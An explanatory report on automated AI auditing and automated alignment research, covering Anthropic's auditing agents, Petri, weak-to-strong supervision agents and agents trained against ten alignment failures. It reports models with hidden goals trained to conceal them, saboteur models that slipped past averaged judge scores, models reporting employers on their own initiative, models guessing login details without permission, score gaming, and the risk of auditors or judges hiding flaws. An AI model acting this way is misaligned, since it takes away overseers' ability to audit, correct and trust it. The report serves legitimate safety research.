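Early systems automated single steps. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write test questions for a chatbot, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons (the small units that make up a network) of an older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with how strongly a neuron had responded to each word, and described what the neuron seemed to detect. It then predicted the neuron's responses from the description alone. A program scored how well the predictions matched the actual responses, and most of the descriptions scored poorly.

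In both projects, people chose the question and ordinary code set the order of the steps. The models only answered requests, so they were predictors. Anthropic has since trained models to answer questions about their own activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Anthropic tested whether the answers could uncover misalignment that fine-tuning had introduced. Researchers can ask such a model about many more things than a list of labels covers, but they still have to decide what to ask.

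An auditing agent makes that decision itself. In July 2025 Anthropic presented three such agents and tested them on models in which researchers had planted flaws, so there was a right answer to find.

The investigating agent played a game that Anthropic had previously set for human researchers. It investigated a model that had a hidden goal and had been trained to keep it secret. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a network. In one investigation, it used these tools and came to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, which it confirmed with further tests.

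A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in another agentic loop. This raised the success rate to 42%. Three of the four human teams that played the same auditing game had found the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026).

The gain from combining runs is smaller than it looks. If runs were independent, four would include at least one right answer 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and 20 would do so 94% of the time. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the outer loop often failed to recognise the right answer. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

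The evaluation agent starts from a behaviour that a researcher names, such as sycophancy. It designs a test, writes and runs the code, and analyses the results. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The red-teaming agent starts without a particular behaviour to look for. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and collects the ones that seem worrying. These conversations revealed seven of ten planted behaviours, but the search was so broad that a person had to read many transcripts to identify them.

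### How Petri works

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, starts with a short instruction from a person, such as to find out whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user claims to be an expert. An auditor model then plans a scenario and plays every part except the model under test. It writes the user's messages, invents tools such as an email account, and makes up what the tools return. It adapts to what that model does, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and researchers read the ones that look worst.

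According to Anthropic, people still form the hypothesis, design the scenario and revise it after seeing the results. In between, Petri builds the test environment, runs the model, reads the transcripts and combines the scores. Testing a hypothesis then takes a researcher only minutes of hands-on work.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Several models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report their employers' wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Researchers then varied the scenario and found that models reported more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. Some models reported harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. Petri ran the conversations, but people chose which features of the scenario to vary.

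Anthropic has since scaled up its own version. It ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. The auditor can now also give the target real tools on isolated computers, including copies of Anthropic's internal code. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall, partly because it more readily believed users who said they had permission to do something harmful.

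Anthropic lists several weaknesses of these audits. Most sessions are in English, few are very long, and the auditor imitates any other AI agents in the scenario instead of using real ones. Anthropic also finds some problems in other ways. Its staff read training records and discovered that some training tasks rewarded models for trying to get past a login screen without permission. They then wrote a test for this behaviour, and every production Claude model guessed at login details in every run.

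The table compares Petri with the other systems.

| Task | System | Who sets the question | Who picks the steps | Who judges | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding offensive replies | Question-writing model (2022) | People | Fixed code | A classifier | One question and reply |
| Labelling neurons | GPT-4 (2023) | People | Fixed code | An automatic score | A few model calls per neuron |
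| Explaining activations | Model trained to answer questions about them | A person or an agent | There is only one step | Whoever asked | One answer |
| Finding a hidden goal | Investigating agent (2025) | People | The agent | A comparison with the planted goal | One long investigation |
| Writing a behavioural test | Evaluation agent (2025) | A person | The agent | A comparison of models with and without the behaviour | From design to analysis of one test |
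| Searching for unknown problems | Red-teaming agent (2025) | People, in very broad terms | The agent | People | Hundreds of parallel conversations |
| Auditing a new model | Petri and its successors | People | The auditor model | A judge model, then people | One session, with up to dozens of conversations |

The later systems choose many more of their own steps, but people still set the question in almost every row. People also still help judge the results when nobody has planted an answer for the system to find.

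### What the judges miss

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how much that human role matters. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. Anthropic's version of Petri audited all five, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within his two-hour limit.

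The judge model had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when the system combined thousands of them. Suppose an audit produces 2,100 transcripts, scored from 1 to 10, and five show clear sabotage. If those five score 10 instead of 1, the average rises by only about 0.02. Even if the judge also wrongly gives high scores to 1% of the others, a person can find all five by reading the roughly 26 high-scoring transcripts.

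The task was unusually hard because the harmless models also behaved erratically. Treutlein and colleagues note that comparing the models' scores with those of the released version of Sonnet 4.5 would have been enough to expose the saboteurs. The task was easy in another way, because the saboteurs left suspicious transcripts, which a model that concealed its sabotage might not have done.

There is less evidence on how often judges misread a single transcript. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) checked their two kinds of behavioural judge by hand. A check like this needs many transcripts to show that errors are rare, because a judge that is wrong 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of getting 30 cases in a row right. One kind of judge only had to answer a narrow question, such as whether the model had used a colleague's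 login, which is a more clearly defined task than rating "deception" in any kind of conversation.

Judges may also favour transcripts from related models. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 rated transcripts less than 0.2 points higher on a 10-point scale when told that Claude had written them. Haiku 4.5 showed a clearer bias. A judge without this bias can still share the target's blind spots. Mythos 5 was both an investigator and the judge for its successor, Mythos 5.1, so if both models classify some harmful behaviour as normal, the audit may miss it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduces this risk by using auditor models from two companies and judge models from three.

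### Fixed questions and adaptive auditors

A predictor could write a list of test questions and grade the answers, so an auditing agent is worth having only if it learns more by adapting its tests as it goes. Adapting clearly helps when the model being audited is itself an agent. Such a model's next action depends on the latest tool outputs and user messages, so a fixed script fails as soon as the model does something unexpected. Each reply has to respond to what the model just did, and people would take far too long to write these replies across thousands of sessions.

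It is less obvious that adapting makes an auditor better at finding problems. The most relevant figures come from *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in language models, each in four ways, and trained the resulting 56 models not to confess. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

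| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of earlier Petri sessions | 30.9% |
| A tool for trying unusual prompts one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same kind of tool, run in bulk | 51.6–58.0% |

With the bulk tools, the agent could hint at what to look for. A helper model then wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent received all the replies at once. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the agent fewer decisions to make. When it had to write each prompt itself, it often used the tools badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the single-prompt tools, the agent never used it.

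The Petri results seem to have helped with some behaviours and distracted the agent from others. In 41 of 64 runs with the results, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users, up from 17 without them. But it identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and many used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri.

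The agent could ask follow-up questions in every condition, so these figures do not compare an adaptive agent with a fixed list of questions. Some of the agent's successes depended on follow-up questions. One planted behaviour, for example, was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and the agent rarely found it through chat alone. When a bulk tool produced examples of users who said they worked at Anthropic, the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. A fixed list would have included that comparison only if somebody had already suspected the behaviour.

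A person who read the same examples could have asked the same follow-up question, but an agent can do this repeatedly. The study involved more than 11,000 investigations, with 16 runs for each combination of 13 sets of tools and 56 models. People could not have approved every question, and a human auditor can't audit the same model twice without remembering the answer. Agents are therefore valuable for comparing auditing methods, even where a skilled person would do better in any single investigation.

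The models hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and had gone through the stronger form of training against confession. Neither adapting nor extra tools helped much on these models. The average success rate was 22%, and no tool added more than about two percentage points. If future models hide their flaws at least as well, the success rates on easier targets will overstate how reliably auditing can find those flaws.

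Adapting can also make a test less realistic. Many capable models recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. An auditor that invents a scenario as it goes along can include implausible details that reveal the test. The Petri team often made tests more realistic by adding background to the auditor's instructions, so that it had less to invent. Together with a filter for unrealistic messages, this roughly halved how often Claude models said they thought they were being tested. But some other models then overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, because the new scenarios made it less prominent.

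Lim and Neo restrict the auditor further. They cut off a real session between a programmer and a coding agent partway and have an auditor continue it for at most three exchanges. When a judge compared transcripts with other real sessions, it picked these audits as the real one 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for Petri scenarios built from scratch.

Even such short audits revealed differences between models. When the user only asked questions, Kimi K3 made changes anyway about twice as often as the next model. But the scores depended more on the scenario than on the model, with the rate of the tested behaviour ranging from 1% to 94% across scenarios. Thinking of the right situation to test therefore matters more than the auditor's skill at conversation, and is still mostly a human job.

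Like Drexler's services, the agents in these audits have a bounded task that ends with the session. They need far less freedom than an agent that runs a research project for days, and most of their actions affect only a simulated world. The main danger is that they might be untrustworthy. An auditor with a hidden objective could ask its successor easy questions, and a judge could give low scores to the transcripts that people most need to read. Developers can check for this by including models with planted flaws in ordinary audits, provided the auditor cannot tell which models these are.

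## Anthropic's automated researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

An auditing agent chooses its own questions, but its work ends with the session. In spring 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme gave agents an open problem in alignment research and let them work on it for five days. The agents scored far higher than the two people who had tried the problem first. The researchers also tried several ways of organising the agents' work, so the study offers some of the most direct evidence on what an AI researcher gains from choosing its own steps.

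### Learning from a weaker teacher

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. It stands in for a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are and can't reliably tell whether its work is good. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this experiment as part of OpenAI's Superalignment programme.

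A strong model can learn from a weaker teacher without copying all of its mistakes, because it has usually picked up most of the relevant skill in pre-training and the labels only have to bring it out. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two on standard language tasks. Training that also reinforced GPT-4's confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much poorer when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, although this is the task that matters most for training assistants.

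These fractions are values of a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). It compares the accuracy of the teacher, of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and of the same student trained on correct labels, which serves as the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a fully supervised student is right 80% of the time. If a student trained on the teacher's labels is right 75% of the time, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, and the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

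Burns and colleagues warned that the analogy with supervising superhuman AI is imperfect. Today's models learn from text by people who are good at these tasks, so good performance may be easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge. Future models may also be very good at imitating people, including their errors, whereas current models' training has done little to teach them the errors a small model makes.

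### Nine agents and a score

Wen and colleagues used two open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a student with four billion. There was a large gap between them to recover, and each training run took less than two hours. The student had to learn one of three yes-or-no judgements, and the researchers tested it both on familiar kinds of question and on less familiar or harder ones:

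| Judgement | Source of training data and familiar test | Source of the other test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Whether an answer to a maths problem is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether a program is right | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

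Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. One method trained the student only on labels the teacher was confident about, and another trained it to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. Their best PGR on the chat data was 0.23.

Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which it calls automated alignment researchers. Each agent had an isolated computer, a place to store code, the human researchers' programs to build on, and a forum for sharing findings with the others. The agents never had the correct labels. To score a method, they sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. They worked only on the chat data because it was the hardest of the three datasets to cheat on. Anthropic disqualified entries in which agents had raised the score without solving the problem.

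After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, this would mean an accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 64.6% for the best human result. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison with people favored the agents. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that an agent does better research per hour than a person, but much stronger evidence that a company can buy a lot of useful research on such a problem for $18,000 without finding more researchers.

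### How one of the methods works

The agents' methods mostly look for ways to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One of them, called EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. It has five steps:

1. Before any training, a program asks the strong model which of two replies is better. It words the question in several ways and presents the replies in both orders. With three wordings, this gives six opinions on each pair.
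2. For each pair, the program records how confident the teacher was, what the strong model thought on average, how much its opinions varied, and whether it agreed with the teacher.
3. The program estimates how often the teacher is wrong on pairs with a given combination of these features. It has no correct labels to check against, so it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
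4. Using Bayes' rule, it combines the teacher's label with the strong model's opinion to get a new probability that each reply is the better one.
5. It trains the strong model on these probabilities, uses the improved model's predictions to estimate the teacher's errors again, and recalculates the labels. It does this twice.

Most of the correction happens in the fourth step. Suppose the teacher says reply B is better. The table shows how likely it is that reply A is better after the program has taken the teacher's answer into account. The figures are invented and assume the teacher is equally reliable whichever reply is better.

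| Strong model's initial probability for A | How often the teacher is right on such pairs | New probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 31% |
| 52% | 60% | 42% |

In the first row, the teacher's label is no better than a guess, so it doesn't affect the result. In the second, the program rejects the teacher's label, and in the third it accepts the label because the teacher is usually right about such pairs. In the last row, the strong model barely favors either label, so the program uses the teacher's label even though the teacher is unreliable.

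Other methods were simpler. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student on the half of the data where the teacher is most confident, then on all the data in smaller steps so that the student keeps what it learned from the cleaner half. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They also found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

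### Results on other data and a larger model

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so 0.97 somewhat overstates how well their best method works, because keeping the highest of many scores partly selects for luck. If chance typically moved each score by 0.03, the best of 100 equally good methods would appear about 0.075 better than it was. Luck can't explain most of the gap between 0.23 and 0.97, but it makes small differences between the agents' methods hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents just planned their submissions more carefully.

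Tests on new data are therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat data to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but left the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgement before training, and that judgement was much poorer for code.

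The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which replies are more helpful. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues call EM Posterior only one of the top-performing ideas, and its PGR of 0.78 was well below the best, but Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective method.

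Their explanation for the failure fits the last row of the table. The underlying model had only weak preferences between the replies in this dataset, so the method had little to correct the labels with. They had asked the model to choose A or B immediately, and think that letting it reason first might have given a clearer signal. One attempt with one method is too little evidence to tell whether the agents' discoveries are useful at this scale. But it shows that a company can't rely on a method elsewhere just because it scored well on small models. Someone has to find out why it worked first.

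The agents' methods don't need correct labels, but the agents found them using a score that a server calculated from correct labels. People supervising a superhuman system would have no such score, which is a deeper difference between the experiment and the problem it represents. They would have to find a method on problems with known answers and hope it works on the rest. Anthropic hopes to apply this approach to research itself, by using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge progress on fuzzy tasks.

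### Fixed and free workflows

Wen and colleagues base most of their findings about the agents' freedom on development runs. They describe these findings as consistent patterns across many runs, but did not test them at full scale.

Anthropic first gave the agents a fixed workflow. An agent had to propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick test to see that the code worked, train the model fully, analyse the result and start again. The agents did worse with this workflow than with none. When they could order their own steps, they often began with a small experiment to check the assumption behind an idea, and ran full training only if the assumption held. The fixed workflow had no step for checking the assumption before full training.

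In a hypothetical example, an agent has ten ideas, eight of which depend on a false assumption, and each full run takes two hours. Testing every idea with a full run would take 20 hours. If a 15-minute experiment can expose each false assumption, the agent needs 2.5 hours for ten small experiments and 4 hours for the two remaining full runs, a total of 6.5 hours.

But a programmer could add a step for small experiments to the fixed workflow, which would then save about as much. Freedom to choose the order of steps is more valuable when the best order varies between ideas in ways that nobody can specify in advance. Both versions were also agents, since the model wrote and ran the code in each. The comparison is therefore evidence against rigid procedures, but we can infer less from it about a predictor whose user decides what to do after each answer.

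A larger study of search strategies shows that a simple rule can sometimes supply the flexibility. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six research systems the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same tools for editing and running code, so that they differed only in how they chose what to try next. Each system ran 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, and did this three times. The simplest system kept a change only if it improved the score. It performed almost exactly as well as the most elaborate one, which explored a branching tree of options.

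The simple system did best on tasks where many small changes helped, and tended to get stuck where few did. So Zou and colleagues wrote a program that started with the simple strategy and began exploring several branches when progress stopped. On average, it beat all six systems. This supports the view that a research process should adapt to the problem, but here a few lines of ordinary code controlled the change in strategy.

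### Ideas before and after the results

Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began. Agents that worked from this pool made much slower progress than agents that came up with ideas along the way. The pool contained too many variations on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Asking for more ideas and having models check and debate them reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and agents committed to a list wasted time on them when they could have changed direction after the first bad results.

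The systems that Zou and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. The one that generated its ideas at the start and carried out each without learning from the others tied for last place. It improved the scores by 13% of their possible range on average, compared with 19% for the two best. The systems differed in other ways too, so this is only supporting evidence.

These findings count against working through a fixed list of experiments from a predictor, but not against asking it for more after each set of results. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this second approach in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. In their system, a language model only described ideas in words. A fixed program had a model turn each idea into code, ran the code and recorded the score. No human or AI repaired experiments that crashed. The program then showed the first model earlier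 ideas with their scores and asked for another batch, including both variations on the successful ideas and new ones.

When the researchers compared this with taking the same number of ideas from GPT-5 without any feedback, the version with feedback was clearly ahead from the second batch onwards. In another experiment, which trained a small model to solve mathematical problems, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4% within ten rounds, slightly above the 68.8% the best student in a Stanford course achieved on the same task. The system did less well at speeding up the training of a small language model. It reduced the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the best human solution takes 2.1 minutes.

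Most of the benefit that Wen and colleagues attribute to generating ideas during the work may therefore come from feedback, which a system can get without controlling the experiments. Si and colleagues used batches of 50 or 80 ideas, so a person could have reviewed every batch before it ran in only about ten reviews.

### Learning from failed runs

The agents could also find out why an experiment had failed. Wen and colleagues contrast this with evolutionary search, in which a program keeps and varies the ideas that score well and ignores everything about an experiment except its score. If a promising method fails because updates to the network grew out of control during training, an evolutionary search might abandon it. An agent can see the problem in the training logs, choose a smaller step size and run the experiment again.

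This advantage is plausible, but an agent may not use the extra information well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with older search programs at tuning the training of a small language model. Every method had 24 hours of computing. The older programs could change 14 settings and learned only from the scores. The most capable agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, could rewrite the training code freely.

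| Method | Error of the trained model (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.991 |
| Agent that edits the code | 0.9770 |
| Best of the older search programs | 0.9768 |
| Search program that sometimes asks Opus 4.6 for settings | 0.9739 |

The agent and the best search program were effectively tied. Some smaller models did badly even with a full record of what had gone wrong. In two of the methods, the settings they chose ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random settings did.

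The combination performed best, and its language model did not act as an agent. On 30% of the trials, a program showed the model recent results and a summary of what the search had learned, and the model replied with a set of values to try. Here, using a model as a predictor in this way was more useful than letting a model edit the code. But the task suited a predictor because people had already reduced the problem to 14 settings. A program that only adjusts settings could not have come up with EM Posterior, and a predictor would need to see the logs of a failed run to diagnose it. Someone could paste the logs into its prompt, but this would be tedious for hundreds of runs.

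### Starting directions

Wen and colleagues did test one choice at full scale. They gave each of the nine agents in one team a different starting direction and gave another team no directions. The directions were short and vague. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one that suggested combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model knows without labels. Another pointed an agent towards tools for looking inside the model.

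The team with directions improved faster and reached a higher final score. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, although they still achieved nearly three times the human researchers' PGR. To measure the convergence, the experimenters had Claude sort each idea into one of 11 families and calculated the entropy of the mix, which the directions kept from collapsing. The entropy is 3.17 bits when nine agents work on nine different families, and falls to 0.92 bits when six work on one family and three on another.

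There was only one team of each kind, and teammates read each other's findings, so this is closer to a single comparison than to nine. The difference also doesn't depend on who writes the directions. People wrote them here, and Clark considers this the only meaningful role they had left, though they had also chosen the problem, built the tests and decided how to score them. A predictor could have supplied nine vague suggestions just as well. Later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) found that guidance from experienced researchers did not improve the agents' results on a different set of problems.

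### Can diversity replace taste?

Wen and colleagues reply to the common objection that models lack research taste by suggesting that, if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, a sufficiently varied set of attempts may replace it. Anthropic similarly suggests that agents could find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would find by judgement.

Whether this works depends on how much each attempt costs. Suppose an expert's ideas succeed one time in 10 and an agent's succeed one time in 100. The expert has about a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 independent attempts, and the agent needs about 105 attempts for the same chance. At $22 an hour, a two-hour experiment costs $44.

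| Ideas that succeed | Attempts for a 65% chance of success | Cost at $44 per attempt | Cost at $10,000 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | $440 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 105 | $4,620 | $1.05 million |

With small models and an automatic score, poor research taste costs an extra $4,000 or so, which may be less than the expert's time is worth. With large models, it costs almost a million dollars more. On a fuzzy task, a person would also have to judge 105 results instead of ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to include many fuzzy tasks.

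The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred versions of self-training may all fail for the same reason, which is why diversity matters. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of diversity by instructing agents to propose similar ideas. On 22 machine-learning competitions, this instruction reduced the share of attempts that earned a medal by 6.9 percentage points for one type of agent and 8.4 for another.

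Zou and colleagues, however, found essentially no correlation between how varied a system's solutions were and how well it did. Systems did slightly better when they moved far from the starting code in a consistent direction. The two results are compatible because Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured the variety of an agent's first few ideas, while Zou and colleagues measured the variety of the code over a whole run of 100 experiments. It may be best to start in many different places and then persist with each approach for a while. Giving nine agents nine starting directions encourages this.

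So the claim is reasonable for choosing among approaches to a problem that is cheap to test and easy to score. Wen and colleagues' experience supports it, since they would have rejected some of the directions that worked. But their agents still needed some taste. Deciding which assumption to check first and when to give up on an idea takes judgement about experiments whose results are not yet known, and the agents did better when they were free to use that judgement. Trying a variety of approaches also could not have shown them whether weak-to-strong supervision was worth five days of work. People had chosen that problem beforehand, partly because it had a score.

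### The experiment nobody ran

The study shows that agents can do this research, but not that the research requires them, because nobody has given a non-agentic system the same problem and budget. In the fairest test, a predictor would propose each experiment after seeing all the earlier results, ordinary software and a separate model would write the code, and a person would approve each run.

In 800 hours, the agents had time for about 400 training runs of two hours each. With nine running at a time, day and night, these would take a little under four days. If each new run had to wait for approval from a person who works eight hours a day, each of the nine lines of work could start about five runs a day instead of 12, and the 400 runs would take about nine days. At five minutes per approval, the person would spend about 33 hours approving runs.

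Repairs could easily take longer than approvals, which take 33 hours. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, between 11% and 27% of each system's experiments crashed, ran out of time or broke a rule of the task. At those rates, 44 to 108 of the 400 runs would fail, and fixing them would take 44 to 108 hours if a person needed an hour for each. Handing only the repairs to an agent would then save more human time than handing over only the approvals.

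## Anthropic's automated researchers on ten alignment failures

In the spring study, agents worked on a single open problem. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave similar agents ten better-known problems, in a study whose latest version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Each problem was a way that language models misbehave, and researchers had already built public tests for it. The agents had to find training methods that reduced one kind of misbehaviour, much as in the sycophancy project. Every agent started afresh after each experiment, so the design also helps to show whether such work needs an agent that can pursue a project for days.

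### How a run worked

For each failure, the team picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. A run started with four agents that searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, with a recipe for each. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel, each repeating the same round:

1. Read the survey and the scores so far, search the web and rank a few candidate methods.
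2. Write up the best candidate as a short paper, along with a program that trains the model.
3. Submit both to monitoring models, which check that the code follows the rules and matches the paper.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, and post its score and the code on a shared forum.

Each run lasted up to 48 hours and ended early if the scores stopped rising. Across the ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. They could not train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, including themselves. For each failure, the evaluator also had one benchmark that the agents did not know about.

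The score works like the PGR of the spring study, but measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes on each benchmark. If a model behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the evaluator combined the shares of the gap closed with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares and takes the *n*th root. Uneven progress therefore lowers the score, and a method scores zero if one benchmark doesn't improve. The best method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but scored only 26% overall, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third.

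So people chose the problem and how to judge solutions before a run began. The agents chose the methods and did the experiments.

### Results on the ten failures

The table gives the best result for each failure. The last column shows how long the agents took to beat the best idea from a group of human researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures.

| Failure | Gap closed | Hours to pass the best human idea |
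|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 0 |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | 40% | No human ideas |
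| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 7.4 |

On the hidden benchmarks, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it improved the larger model too. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so these tests provide little evidence about the biggest commercial models.

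Petri, the auditing tool, was a harder test because it generates new scenarios and the team had not used it to select these methods. The trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. Petri rates behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. In audits with three exchanges, the best method for prompt injection lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect rating. The best method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

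The team rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But its tests were small, and they reliably registered only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had similar trouble. These agents were as free as the others to plan and experiment, so the difference came from scoring them on only one benchmark.

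### The comparison with human researchers

The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30. The team carried out every idea as written, training the model three times with different random starting points. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

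Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The human researchers submitted a plan and never saw a result, so they could not correct a wrong setting. This was a severe handicap because a single unimproved benchmark reduces the score to zero. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and the only one for power seeking failed the check on general abilities. On the other four failures, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

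The agents also had many more tries than people did. Their figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, while people submitted between one and seven ideas per failure. Even by the 6.4-hour mark, a team of five agents had probably tested 20 or more methods. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, at least for deception. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs. The six human ideas averaged 20%, although the best came much closer to the agents' result.

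The human researcher's idea was similar to the agents'. The model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but may say Sydney if the user offers a tip for that answer. Both the researcher and the agents decided to collect the model's own answers to plain questions and train it to give the same answers under pressure. The researcher focused on prompts where the model had given in. The agents added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything. An experienced person can evidently come up with much the same approach in a day, but only the agents could then test and adjust theirs.

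The agents' more convincing advantage is cost. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour, not counting the chips that trained the models, while human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one idea from a human. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the tests, let agents find promising methods, and then refine them.

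### Starting from a human idea

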